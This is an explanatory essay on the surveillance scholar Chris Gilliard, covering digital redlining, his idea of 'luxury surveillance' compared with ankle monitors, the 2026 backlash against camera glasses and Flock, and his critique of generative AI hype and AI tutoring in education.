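# Chris Gilliard on Surveillance, AI Hype and Existential Risk

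## Who is Chris Gilliard, and how did he come to study surveillance?

Chris Gilliard is an American writer and scholar of privacy and surveillance, known online as Hypervisible. He began teaching English at Macomb Community College, in the suburbs of Detroit, in 2007. He built his reputation while teaching there, through essays in Wired and The Atlantic and, in 2019, testimony to Congress on how financial companies use personal data. From 2022 to 2024 he held a Just Tech Fellowship, which paid for him to read and write full time. He now co-directs the Critical Internet Studies Institute, an independent research and training organisation, with the sociologist Joan Donovan. He is best known for the idea of luxury surveillance, which is tracking that people choose and often pay for because they see it as a benefit or a mark of status.

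Since the release of ChatGPT, he has also commented extensively on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. He particularly objects to AI hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will do that go beyond the evidence and help sell it or make it seem inevitable. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage that AI and data systems already do, such as discrimination, intrusive monitoring and wrongful arrest. Some of that damage happened close to home for Gilliard. The first two known wrongful arrests based on face recognition took place in Detroit, according to the local news site Deadline Detroit.

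He came to these subjects from teaching writing. According to his *CV*, he earned his doctorate in rhetoric and composition at Purdue University in 2003. His dissertation, *Sports, power, and the black body*, was about the stories Americans tell about Black athletes. Two old stereotypes, the good Negro and the dangerous animal, had given way to a wider range of stories, but Gilliard argued that the newer ones only looked more generous. He also thought sport was a good way to approach race in class, because students already knew its myths and would talk about race in that context when they might not elsewhere. In his later work on gadgets, he similarly picks a familiar object and asks what it does to the people it monitors. His online name echoes a paper he gave in 2000, six years before Twitter existed, on "Black hypervisibility" in the mass media.

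### The filter at Macomb

A web filter turned Gilliard, a scholar of rhetoric, towards technology. He recalled in *Through to Thriving*, an interview with Navaroli (2025) for a technology policy podcast, that his students could not do the research he wanted them to do because the college filtered its internet connection. Filters of this kind blocked parts of the Bible, a poem by June Jordan, a long Playboy interview with Jimmy Carter, and anything by E. E. Cummings, whose surname the software flagged as obscene. Anyone determined to reach the material the filter was meant to block could usually find a way round it.

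The policy affected Gilliard's students more than it would have at a richer institution, where it would have been a nuisance. Many of them had no internet at home, or held several jobs and did their coursework in whatever hours they had on campus, so the college's version of the internet was nearly the only one they had. He started a campaign to reverse the policy. On his CV, he dates his "legal and union engagement" with the college's rules on surveillance, privacy and access to information from 2011.

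He set out the argument in "Digital Redlining, Access, and Privacy", a May 2016 essay written with a colleague, Hugh Culik. Gilliard and Culik describe a student they call Nina, who decides to write about revenge porn after a class discussion. She searches in a campus computer lab and gets pages about Revenge, a television drama. She isn't told that a filter is blocking results, so she reasonably concludes that there isn't much to say about the subject and picks another. Gilliard and Culik contrast her with a schoolgirl of the 1990s whose search for Cummings set off a buzzer at the librarian's desk. The girl was humiliated, but she knew that something had stopped her. Later that year, in *Digital Redlining and Privacy*, an episode of the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, Gilliard said that if you don't understand filtering, you "often don't know what you're not getting".

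A blocked search is a problem of access, but it led Gilliard to surveillance because a modern filter also logs who ran into its limits and when. The college's policies determine how long that record is kept and which outside companies may see it. Under those conditions, Gilliard and Culik wrote, "curiosity looks a lot like transgression." A student who tried to find out what the filter blocked could have that search blocked too, and recorded under her name.

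### Redlining, old and digital

Redlining was the practice of refusing or limiting loans in certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race or ethnic origin, even when individual applicants were creditworthy. The name comes from the red lines that marked those areas on maps. Gilliard and Culik write that the practice began informally and became institutional with the National Housing Act of 1934. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps of the largest American cities and coloured each area to show how freely lenders should lend there. In Detroit, redlining shut out African Americans, as well as Eastern Europeans and Arabs. The city's six-foot Birwood Wall still marks where a white neighbourhood once ended and a Black one began. Gilliard grew up two miles from 8 Mile Road. He told Navaroli that loans and investment were available on one side of the road but not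 on the other.

Digital redlining is unequal access to information and technology along lines of race and class. Gilliard distinguishes it from the "digital divide", an older term. In *Pedagogy and the Logic of Platforms*, published in EDUCAUSE Review in 2017, he wrote that the divide is a noun and redlining is a verb. The grammar is shaky, but the distinction is a good one. While a divide can result from many forces for which nobody in particular is responsible, someone sets up a filter to carry out a policy and could set it up differently.

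Gilliard and Culik's evidence that colleges do this along class lines comes from interviews and acceptable-use policies, the documents that tell students what they may do on the network. They began with about 30 policies from community colleges. They then interviewed chief information officers at four types of institution, along with two people at large research universities, and collected policies from every type, 109 in all. They found that research universities tended to describe the network as a shared environment in which many people had a stake. Colleges that stressed job training described it as a tool for delivering what the school had decided to deliver, and dwelt on prohibited uses. These findings fit their thesis, but the essay gives no counts, and a policy that shows how a college talks about its network doesn't establish what its filter blocked.

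Better numbers have since come from schools. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) reports a survey in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked teachers whether filtering could make it harder for students to complete assignments. In schools with high rates of poverty, 62 percent said yes, compared with 50 percent in schools with lower rates. The gap runs in the direction Gilliard would expect, but it is smaller than the word "redlining" might suggest. The survey can't measure the other half of his argument, that a student with a laptop and broadband at home finishes the assignment there.

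The analogy is also loose about intent. Gilliard and Culik insist that the original redlining was a conscious policy. Digital redlining can be conscious too, when somebody decides what is "good enough" for a certain kind of student, but they allow that it also happens because nobody questioned a design. Carelessness with unequal effects deserves a name and a remedy, but it is a weaker charge than the one against the mapmakers of the 1930s, and readers who hear only the word "redlining" may think Gilliard is making the stronger one.

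When Navaroli credited Gilliard with coining the term, he corrected her, saying he had helped to popularise it but was fairly sure Jathan Sadowski and Astra Taylor had used it in an article before his own appeared. He gave his first talks on the subject in the autumn of 2015. The term is now used most often in arguments about broadband, and Gilliard uses it that way too. An internet provider once told him he could not have broadband in his downtown loft because of a few feet's difference in the position of a telephone pole. He talked the technician into connecting him anyway, which most people can't count on being able to do. In Los Angeles, families in some formerly redlined neighbourhoods pay $240 a year more for the same gigabit service than families in affluent ones, according to Santa Clara University's *A Law Professor Uncovers Internet Pricing Discrimination*. The infrastructure law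 passed under President Biden required the Federal Communications Commission to write rules for equal access to broadband, but an appeals court struck them down, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Digital discrimination*.

### Being watched in Detroit

Gilliard learned the technical side of surveillance through the filter, but he traces the feeling behind his work to his childhood. Electric car locks became common in the 1970s, and he remembers walking down the street as a boy and hearing drivers lock their doors as he came near, sometimes with their windows down. He told Navaroli that the drivers were never neighbours. They were passing through, yet by locking their doors they treated him as the one who did not belong on his own street.

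Gilliard concedes that few people would call a car lock a surveillance technology, and they would be right, since it records nothing. He offers it as a symbol. As with the devices he writes about now, the owner buys a feeling of safety, and a stranger on the pavement becomes a suspect as a result.

Policing also shaped Gilliard's interest in surveillance. He grew up shortly after Detroit disbanded a police unit called STRESS (Stop the Robberies, Enjoy Safe Streets), which by his recollection killed 13 people in a short span, 12 of them Black. The unit relied heavily on closely watching Black neighbourhoods. Years later, he found that the scholar Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters* described what he had sensed as a child. As he summarises it, the book puts anti-Blackness at the root of surveillance and of the technologies of prison and policing. On this view, better engineering will not fix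 the unequal effects of a new camera or database, because such technologies continue an older habit of watching Black people. This is a strong historical claim, and Gilliard mostly adopts it from Browne rather than arguing for it himself.

Gilliard was also influenced by people he first came across on Twitter, including the legal scholar Frank Pasquale and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. He takes the idea of obscurity from Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger. In an interview at the University of Virginia's law school, he described it as being able to worship, see a doctor, meet friends and otherwise go about one's business without harassment in what is supposed to be a free society.

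Gilliard also borrowed his definition of privacy, and says so. Before the interview with Navaroli, he asked a friend, the surveillance scholar Sava Saheli Singh, how she would define it, and liked her answer so much that he used it. Singh defines privacy as "the right and agency" that a person or community should have to "reasonably avoid/evade scrutiny" of body, data or property. Unlike the everyday notion, this definition lets a community hold the right as well as an individual, which suits a neighbourhood that the police watch as a whole. It also requires that people have the agency to use the right. Nina may have had every right to look up her topic in private, but she had no means of doing so on a logged campus machine. Nearly everyone agrees that some scrutiny is fair, such as scrutiny of a police officer's conduct, but the word "reasonably" leaves open which kinds are.

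### A public career without a face

In November 2019, a House of Representatives task force held a hearing on big data in finance. The House Financial Services Committee's staff memo, *Banking on Your Data* (2019), lists Gilliard as a witness alongside a consumer advocate and a computer scientist from Brown University. Gilliard says he was there because somebody knew his work from Twitter.

In his written testimony, *Banking on Your Data*, Gilliard (2019) looked well beyond colleges. He counted as digital redlining a case uncovered by ProPublica, in which advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to keep Black people from seeing housing advertisements. He also used the idea of predatory inclusion, from the scholars Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier, in which a company offers an excluded group something it has long lacked, but on terms that undo the benefit. His example was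 Earnin, a cash-advance app that invited users to leave a "tip". The suggested tip on a one-week advance of $100 was $9, equivalent to a loan with 469 percent annual interest.

He also told the committee that consent, as companies practise it, protects nobody, because no one can opt out of being a "customer" of the credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a product will not harm consumers before selling it, much as makers of food and drugs must. He added that he was not calling for self-regulation and that regulators needed more power. He did not say what evidence would be enough. Deciding that is the main difficulty with a credit-scoring model, whose harms may show only across thousands of borrowers.

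All this time he was teaching ten courses a year, so he mostly wrote short posts. He spends much of each day reading, using an RSS reader, news alerts and a range of papers including the Financial Times, then posts an article with a line or two of comment. One of those lines, "every future imagined by a tech company is worse than a previous iteration", ended up on T-shirts. When the Washington Post profiled him in September 2021, he had only 24,000 Twitter followers, though reporters at Vice, USA Today and the Associated Press were already using him as an expert on Amazon's Ring doorbells. He credits Twitter with much of his career, including his chance to write for Wired and The Atlantic. He says he left the day Elon Musk took over because he expected the site to become a channel for right-wing politics. He later moved to Bluesky, where he finds the reach much smaller.

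He does all of this without showing his face. He told Navaroli that the Washington Post profile almost did not run because he would only allow photographs that left his face out. He describes this rule as not feeding "the machine". He became stricter about it during the pandemic, when colleges made students film their faces and scan their bedrooms for remote exams, and people got used to looking into strangers' homes. He knows that many people in that position could not refuse, but he could, and he thought that refusing publicly would make it easier for the next person to say no.

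With the fellowship, Gilliard stopped teaching ten courses a year. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Chris Gilliard* page, its purpose was to create a taxonomy of new surveillance technologies, based on what data they collect, whom they collect it from and how companies handle it, and to interview people in the communities most affected. He now runs the Luxury Surveillance Lab, a programme at the Critical Internet Studies Institute.

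His book for MIT Press, also titled *Luxury Surveillance*, is late. Biographies such as *Chris Gilliard*, from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, gave its publication date as 2025. Navaroli still described it as forthcoming in November of that year, as did Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology in July 2026. It does not seem to have come out by early December 2026. For now, readers who want to judge the idea must piece it together from his essays and interviews.

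## What is luxury surveillance, and does the comparison hold?

The idea began when Gilliard compared Apple Watches and Fitbits to ankle monitors in a throwaway remark online. He told an audience at UVA Law in 2023 that the comparison had seemed mundane to him and that he had assumed everyone thought the same. He developed the idea with David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture who has since died, and they published it in 2021 as *Luxury Surveillance*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life.

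Gilliard and Golumbia contrast luxury surveillance with imposed surveillance, which people don't want but cannot refuse. "Luxury" refers less to price than to how buyers see themselves. Travellers who pay for Global Entry, an American border programme, submit to extra checks and come away feeling trusted. Refugees must repeatedly show their papers and may have to wear a tracking device.

In October 2022 Gilliard took the idea to a wider readership in *The Rise of ‘Luxury Surveillance’*, an article in The Atlantic. He describes a morning in a house full of Amazon products. A bedside device has monitored the sleeper's body all night, a wristband called Halo rates its owner's voice as low in energy, and a neighbourhood app shows doorbell footage of overturned bins. He calls such gadgets "mechanisms of control" because they gather data for use in changing behaviour, and he likens them to the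 surveillance technology that police use in Detroit. He also writes that STRESS, the Detroit police unit, killed 22 people, 21 of them Black, which is a higher toll than he later recalled to Navaroli.

### The watch and the ankle monitor

Ankle monitors and Apple Watches have become more alike in the data they can collect. For almost two decades, ankle monitors only showed the authorities whether the wearer was at home. The activist James Kilgore, whom Gilliard quotes, says they have since gained GPS, biometric measurement, cameras and audio recording. An Apple Watch also tracks location. Gilliard and Golumbia add that it has the potential to collect blood pressure, blood glucose and heart readings, more than a parole officer may gather without a specific warrant, though the watches on sale in 2021 had no glucose sensor.

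The resemblance is older than the Apple Watch. Walker, in *Reconsidering the Ankle Monitor*, describes two psychology students at Harvard in the 1960s, Robert and Ralph Schwitzgebel, who hoped to reform young offenders by rewarding good behaviour. Ralph and a colleague patented a tracking device that, much like a Fitbit, was worn on the wrist and meant to encourage its wearer to do the right thing.

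Data from ankle monitors and smartwatches usually ends up with a private company. In These Times' *Shackles Aren't "Bracelets"* reports that public authorities tend to own ankle-monitor records while contractors keep the databases, and that Michigan and Florida require contractors to hold the data for at least seven years. Many German programmes delete it after two months. But unlike a smartwatch, an ankle monitor exists to report to someone who can put the wearer in jail.

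Amazon made a version of this point in reply to the Atlantic article. It said nobody views a customer's Halo health data without permission, and the wristbands have no GPS and cannot track anyone. Gilliard answered that location is only one kind of tracking and that circumstances change quickly. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, had asked New York University's law school to audit its products. The audit, published in December 2021, promised more openness about Ring's dealings with police. Seven months later, a senator revealed that Ring had given police doorbell footage 11 times that year without the owners' consent.

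Wearers pay for both devices, but a watch costs a few hundred dollars once. According to the technology magazine Logic, people on ankle monitors often have to pay $5 to $20 a day for a device that retails for $150 to $250. Even at the lowest rate, they have paid the full retail price within two months.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to taking the device off. Someone who tires of a watch can leave it in a drawer. Someone with an ankle monitor has to keep it on and charge it for two hours at a time on a two-foot cable. If the battery dies, many parole officers suspect the wearer let it die on purpose. *Electronic Monitoring*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that a lost GPS signal can trigger an arrest warrant and that a person whose bus runs late can be sent back to prison. New America's *A Wearable Wiretap* points out that many people living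 under such rules are still awaiting trial.

Gilliard and Golumbia exaggerate when they write that people with fitness trackers are "effectively putting themselves on parole and paying for the privilege", because fitness trackers lack the defining feature of parole, which is punishment for breaking its rules.

Gilliard partly grants this. In The Atlantic he attributes the difference largely to context, since some people wear a device to improve themselves and others wear one because the state is exercising its power over them. In Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms, with Chris Gilliard* (2022), he said that even if everyone were watched constantly, the most vulnerable would feel the force of it and the powerful would face no consequences. That is persuasive, but it is in tension with his claim to Navaroli that the watch and the monitor are "essentially the same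 technology". If a device's effect on its wearer depends on power, the shared sensors matter less than he suggests.

Consent does not cleanly separate the Apple Watch from the ankle monitor. Officials often present electronic monitoring as a humane substitute for prison, as the legal scholar Kate Weisburd notes in *Punitive Surveillance*, and American courts increasingly reason that defendants chose it, so on paper the ankle monitor is voluntary too. In workplace wellness programmes, an employee may "volunteer" health data because the employer pays a bonus to those who do, which in effect fines everyone else. Most Apple Watch owners would lose nothing by refusing, while the employee would lose money and the parolee would lose their liberty. These are differences of degree, but the parolee's loss is so much greater that "essentially the same" is the wrong phrase.

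### From choice to compulsion

Gilliard's larger claim is that buying surveillance helps it spread. People who are free to refuse tracking buy it because they expect to benefit, and their enthusiasm makes it look normal, even enviable. Institutions then impose similar tools on people who cannot refuse, and eventually the harms reach the buyers as well.

Gilliard doubts that the benefits were ever real. A friend in Beverly Hills bought a Ring doorbell against his advice and was soon sending him clips of people lingering outside and asking whether to call the police. Later, somebody threw eggs at cars in Gilliard's own neighbourhood, which has a large Arab and Muslim population, and a neighbour offered to send the police his own Ring footage. Gilliard declined because he thought a police call could do a child far more harm than the egg had done him, and he cleaned his car with vinegar.

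Gilliard and Golumbia assert that Ring owners are no safer than before and feel less safe, but they give no figures. At UVA, Gilliard cited the journalist Cyrus Farivar, who had asked police about the doorbells, and said that officers admit when they are being candid that the cameras draw them into trivial complaints. That is a reason to distrust Ring's advertising, but it doesn't measure crime. The Nexus of Privacy's *Privacy News* also notes research suggesting that doorbell cameras make delivery drivers nervous.

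He is similarly sceptical about wearables. He says the research he has read finds no strong link between trackers and better health, and he thinks they make people anxious. He advises people to go for a walk and go to bed on time. That is probably good advice for most people, but a small average effect can hide a large benefit to a few, such as someone with an undiagnosed heart condition.

Normalisation is harder to test. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, theorises that people come to accept surveillance through small intrusions, and that no legal rule stops them from tolerating everything. Hartzog and Selinger, from whom Gilliard took the idea of obscurity, co-wrote it, so it is not quite independent support.

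Camera glasses fit the theory well. Google's attempt to sell them in 2013 failed. Meta's version, made with the owner of Ray-Ban, sold about seven million pairs in 2025, after two million in the previous two years combined, according to Gulf News' *‘Pervert glasses’ spark privacy backlash across Europe* (2026). Meta then made a marketing deal with Kylie Jenner, which suggests it is selling the glasses as an aspirational product. But Meta's glasses also look better and do more than Google's did, so the sales don't show that years of smartwatches and doorbells had made people more willing to accept them. Some other surveillance products lost users. Gilliard observed in 2023 that people were abandoning voice assistants, even though Amazon had practically given them away. Amazon discontinued Halo the same year.

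The evidence is thinnest for the claim that surveillance moves from voluntary purchase to compulsion. In the central example, the order is reversed, since courts used ankle monitors long before anyone could buy an Apple Watch. Punitive tracking has also moved into the consumer market. A Florida company has sold parents GPS tracking much like the kind used on parolees, according to Truthout's *Big Brother Steps Closer as Parents Shackle Teens to Ankle Monitors*.

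Makers of imposed surveillance devices have plainly borrowed from the design of consumer gadgets. Gilliard and Golumbia describe the ShadoWatch, a tamperproof wristwatch for people on parole or probation that measures heart rate and carries messages. Its maker advertises it as "attractive". Authorities also make some parolees and immigrants use SmartLINK, a surveillance app.

Gilliard told Navaroli that workers would be among the next people unable to refuse surveillance. He mentioned Axon's body cameras for shop and hospital staff, and smart glasses that Amazon is making for its own workforce. Axon, which supplies body cameras to police, launched the retail and healthcare version in 2024, and in October 2025 Amazon unveiled glasses that scan parcels and show delivery drivers where to go. Both products can be explained without luxury surveillance, since Axon adapted a police product and Amazon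 wants faster deliveries. Gilliard said only that he "imagines" most of Amazon's workers will not be able to say no, which is a reasonable guess given how much control employers have over equipment. Consumer adoption could still make imposed surveillance easier, because customers who are used to camera glasses may object less when a driver wears them to the door.

His last step, that the harms also reach the buyers, is better supported. The people whose footage Ring handed over had paid for their cameras. Stalkers soon began using AirTags, the trackers Apple sells for finding lost keys, as critics had warned. Gilliard adds that when women receive doorbell cameras as protection against violent partners, the partners often use the devices to terrorise them further.

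He stresses such cases as a tactic, because when he talked about harm to marginalised people, listeners told him that they still needed their packages. He thinks many of them believe they will always be "on the right end of the camera". Franks similarly observes in *Democratic Surveillance* that privacy campaigns become active when surveillance affects "average Americans". The risk of appealing to self-interest is that better encryption can satisfy a doorbell owner who worries about Amazon without helping the teenager whom the camera records on the pavement.

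### Should some of these devices exist at all?

Gilliard accepts the label "abolitionist". He believes that many surveillance technologies should not exist and that people should reject them in every way they can. He thinks Meta's glasses exist mainly to make constant surveillance normal and harassment easier. When people bring up other uses, he replies that you can also use an AK as a doorstop.

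His best-known comparison is with asbestos. He told the Washington Post that nobody would look at it and say "We can't outlaw chemistry", yet people say of facial recognition that you can't outlaw maths. The comparison answers that argument, because banning a product does not ban the science behind it. Asbestos was useful too, but that did not make it safe to keep. The comparison is weaker on harm, because asbestos fibres damage lungs whoever installs them, while the harm from a camera depends on who is wearing it and where the pictures go. Geo News' *Europe eyes battle over 'pervert' AI glasses* (2026) carries a photograph of Mark Morad, a visually impaired Egyptian student, with a pair of Meta's glasses. A camera that describes the street is useful to someone who cannot see it.

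Regulation could protect that use and forbid others, for instance by banning facial recognition on glasses or requiring images to stay on the device. Gilliard's own exceptions are consistent with this approach. At UVA he said that people who feel they need cameras at home should keep the footage on a server in the basement, without involving Amazon or the police. He told Navaroli that a fitness device would be welcome if it didn't send data to a company that passes it to an authoritarian government. In both cases he objects to where the data goes, which legislators can regulate. The Real Life essay also ends by calling for a richer set of regulatory measures.

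Gilliard distrusts policy debates that assume the product is staying. He compares them to a restaurant that poisons its customers and then announces that its new recipe poisons 20 percent fewer. He would rather begin with the questions he gave the Carnegie Council, including whether a technology can do what its makers claim, who suffers even when it works as intended, and whether it solves a problem better than existing methods do. AirTags do badly on the last question, since a hook by the door also stops people losing their keys. These questions are more useful than the label "luxury surveillance" because they can lead to a ban in one case and a rule about data storage in another.

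### The backlash of 2026

Gilliard told Navaroli in November 2025 that "more and more pushback is inevitable". He said people used to be scandalised when he compared a gadget to an ankle monitor, but now nobody argues with him about it. That is weak evidence, because people who disagree may not come to his talks. Events over the following year are better evidence.

In Europe, men secretly filmed women with camera glasses, and footage appeared online. Critics began to call the devices "pervert glasses", and Oslo banned them in schools in September 2026. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, describes how quickly the pressure grew. On 19 November, after examining six models, the Dutch privacy regulator told shoppers not to buy such glasses for everyday use yet. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, with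 a ruling expected by 24 December. Meta relies on a small white light to warn bystanders, but in a study by HateAid, a German group that wants one model banned, 61 percent of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal. Even so, EU governments are backing changes to data protection law that could make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings.

In the United States, much of the anger fell on Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras photograph number plates for the police. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The opposition crossed party lines. Left-leaning Tempe, Arizona, and nearby right-leaning Cave Creek switched off their cameras within three hours of each other, according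 to Fortune (2026).

Michigan Public (2026) reported that many residents feared local data was helping the federal government to deport people. The doorbell company Ring also played a part. It ran a Super Bowl advert about finding lost dogs, then ended its partnership with Flock, and several cities cut their own ties with Flock soon afterwards. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, notes that Flock had nothing to do with the advert. The episode is the best evidence that the public now connects doorbell cameras with police cameras on the road, as Gilliard has urged for years.

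His prediction of more resistance has held up so far. But plate readers are imposed surveillance, and many of the complaints about glasses come from people being filmed by them. Neither campaign shows buyers giving up devices they chose for themselves, which would be the test of whether they had come to see those devices as surveillance.

Flock also remains very large. In February 2026 it had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, and some places, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, have kept it, according to Lee (2026) in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Tempe says its cameras helped solve crimes, but it gave them up over the risk of misuse and will not hire another company to replace them. Flock has competitors, as Centers (2026) points out in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, so other cities may hire one of them instead.

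## Why does he reject the promises made for generative AI?

Gilliard has never used ChatGPT, says he never will, and told Navaroli he has no idea what the website looks like. Soon after ChatGPT was released, his late friend Golumbia argued that it should not exist, and Gilliard thinks he was right. His most personal reason concerns literacy. It was once illegal to teach Black Americans to read, and within recent memory they could not borrow books from some libraries. He finds it strange that, after such a bloody struggle, a few very rich people now offer a machine that supplies "the one answer", and he is a little surprised that academics have embraced it so readily.

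That history explains his refusal, but a chatbot doesn't stop anyone from reading. The more likely danger is that people stop practising skills they once had to use, and there is some evidence for it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. This supports careful design more than total avoidance. A critic who refuses to use the technology must also rely on other people's accounts of what it can do, and those accounts soon go out of date.

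### Was it "not ready for prime time"?

Gilliard was sceptical of AI well before ChatGPT. On the podcast 25 Years of Ed Tech, recorded during the pandemic, he said companies sometimes used the term for a process they did not want to explain or did not understand themselves. He borrowed Jathan Sadowski's phrase "Potemkin AI" for systems whose abilities were a myth, and added that hidden human workers often did the job. He also described essay-grading software that students had beaten by working out which word and sentence lengths it rewarded. He tweeted that people should stop calling this cheating, and computer scientists replied that he should not call the software AI.

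In his March 2023 essay *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future*, Gilliard wrote that ChatGPT was by many accounts "not ready for prime time". He quoted the critic Dan McQuillan, who had called it a "bullshit generator", and noted that it confidently stated falsehoods. That was a fair warning about the chatbots of early 2023. In November 2025 Gilliard was still unsure how well AI agents worked, or whether they ever fully would. These systems carry out tasks in several steps, often with access to a person's accounts and files.

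Later progress has undercut his doubts about agents, and "bullshit generator" is no longer a serious description of what AI systems can do. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

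A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a patient who cannot afford a doctor has no such program to check a chatbot's diagnosis. Gilliard's worry about confident errors still applies wherever nobody checks the output. He can no longer base much of his case on the claim that the technology is a sham, though his better arguments don't depend on it.

### Living inside someone else's imagination

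The 2023 essay grew out of a conversation at Princeton with the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who argues that "most people are forced to live inside someone else's imagination." She says elite fantasies about efficiency, profit and social control are nightmares for some of the people who have to live in them. Gilliard applied this to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who looked forward to AI medical advisers "for people who can't afford care" and to students learning with ChatGPT. Gilliard wrote that a chatbot has no imagination, so the future on offer is the one its creators and boosters imagine. He said this future would have error-prone software treating poor patients and tutoring poor students, and he saw that as the kind of dystopia OpenAI says it wants to prevent.

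The argument's strength is its focus on who decides. In his tweet, Altman takes it for granted that some people cannot afford care and offers them a product, without asking whether they would rather have a clinic. A more accurate chatbot would not settle that question, and might make it easier for governments to avoid. But "forced" is a poor description of how ChatGPT spread. Gilliard mentions reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and most early users signed up because they wanted to. The word fits better when a university or an employer chooses the software.

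Altman had also tweeted that ChatGPT should be politically neutral by default, but that users should be able to have it take a side if they wanted. Gilliard replied that if "the dial can be turned to suit anyone's politics", it can be turned to suit fascists and racists too. He compared this to Mark Zuckerberg's talk of "community" at Facebook, where the admirable-sounding goal of connecting the world also meant connecting white supremacists with one another and amplifying their posts. Gilliard found it worrying that Altman might not have understood this, and thought it would be worse if he had understood and meant to go ahead anyway.

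The comparison with Facebook only partly works. A chatbot can flatter an extremist, but it doesn't connect him with thousands of others. A company can also let users choose a conservative or a socialist slant while refusing to write racist abuse for either. Altman mentioned no such limits in his tweet. Gilliard was right to notice this, but he wrote as though no limits were possible.

A year later, Google showed what can happen when the company chooses the settings for everyone. Its Gemini chatbot produced images of racially diverse German soldiers in Wehrmacht uniforms and seemed to avoid generating white people at all. Google apologised and paused its images of people. In The Atlantic, Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, began by asking whether there was a right way to create fake images of Nazis. He called Google's approach "synthetic inclusion",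 a superficial diversity applied to a system that will never fully mirror reality. Mind Matters' *Google Gemini Presents a Past That Never Happened* (2024) took his "deeper problem" to be that AI is not a mind. The passage it quotes makes the more practical point that the software turns developers' priorities into code meant to engage users, and does not treat all users equally.

A better image generator would get the uniforms right, but its developers would still be choosing what to correct and for whom. This part of Gilliard's critique has held up well, but he doesn't offer an alternative. He objects to either users or the company setting a chatbot's politics, and he ends the 2023 essay by saying that only people can build something better. That offers little help to a regulator dealing with chatbots that people already use.

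### Good enough for whom?

In early 2024, Arizona State University became the first university to partner with OpenAI, giving its students and staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise. Possible uses included AI avatars as "study buddies" and personal tutors in science and mathematics. Gilliard discussed the deal that February with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on their podcast about AI hype, in the episode *Universities Anxiously Buy in to the Hype* (2024).

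The university's chief information officer had said such tools were levelling the playing field. Gilliard thought they reflected an idea of "what's good enough for certain students". He doubted that Altman would use an AI therapist or diagnostician himself, but said he could be wrong. Hanna recalled a Google executive who did not want the company's medical AI used in his own family's care, and Gilliard called this saying "the quiet part out loud". Gilliard had made the same complaint about web filters at community colleges.

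Gilliard expected richer families to find a way to avoid generative AI. Wealthier parents had led some of the resistance to surveillance in schools, and he wondered whether they would next demand a guarantee that their children would deal only with humans.

Gilliard also doubted that students could give meaningful consent. The people who deploy classroom software often don't know how its maker will use the data later, so they can't explain it to anyone else. Arizona State promised "enterprise grade" security in its press release but said little about what privacy would mean in a class where students write about their beliefs and intimate experiences. Gilliard remembered a computer science professor who had used a chatbot to answer students' questions without telling them it was a chatbot. Gilliard had written that the professor was exploiting his students, and the professor "did not respond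 well".

On jobs, he noticed that the coverage quoted administrators but no individual instructors. Arizona State was inviting its staff to suggest uses for ChatGPT, and he predicted that many would "brainstorm their way into their own firing". He thought adjuncts were most at risk, because they have insecure contracts and teach many of the composition classes. He offered no evidence that the university planned such cuts. His argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a university has more reason to replace a teacher with software that works.

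### What the tutoring trials found

Randomised trials of AI tutoring reported in 2026 had very different results. The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons. The other classes continued with their regular lessons, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. But The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) points out that the students who were already strongest gained most, which counts against the expectation that AI will narrow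 the gap between stronger and weaker students.

Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, randomly assigning whole grades either to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions or to keep their usual remedial teaching. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor. Students barely used Khanmigo. The median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes.

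Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied the classes of 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors designed themselves. The gain was measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, and its plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the true benefit could be small.

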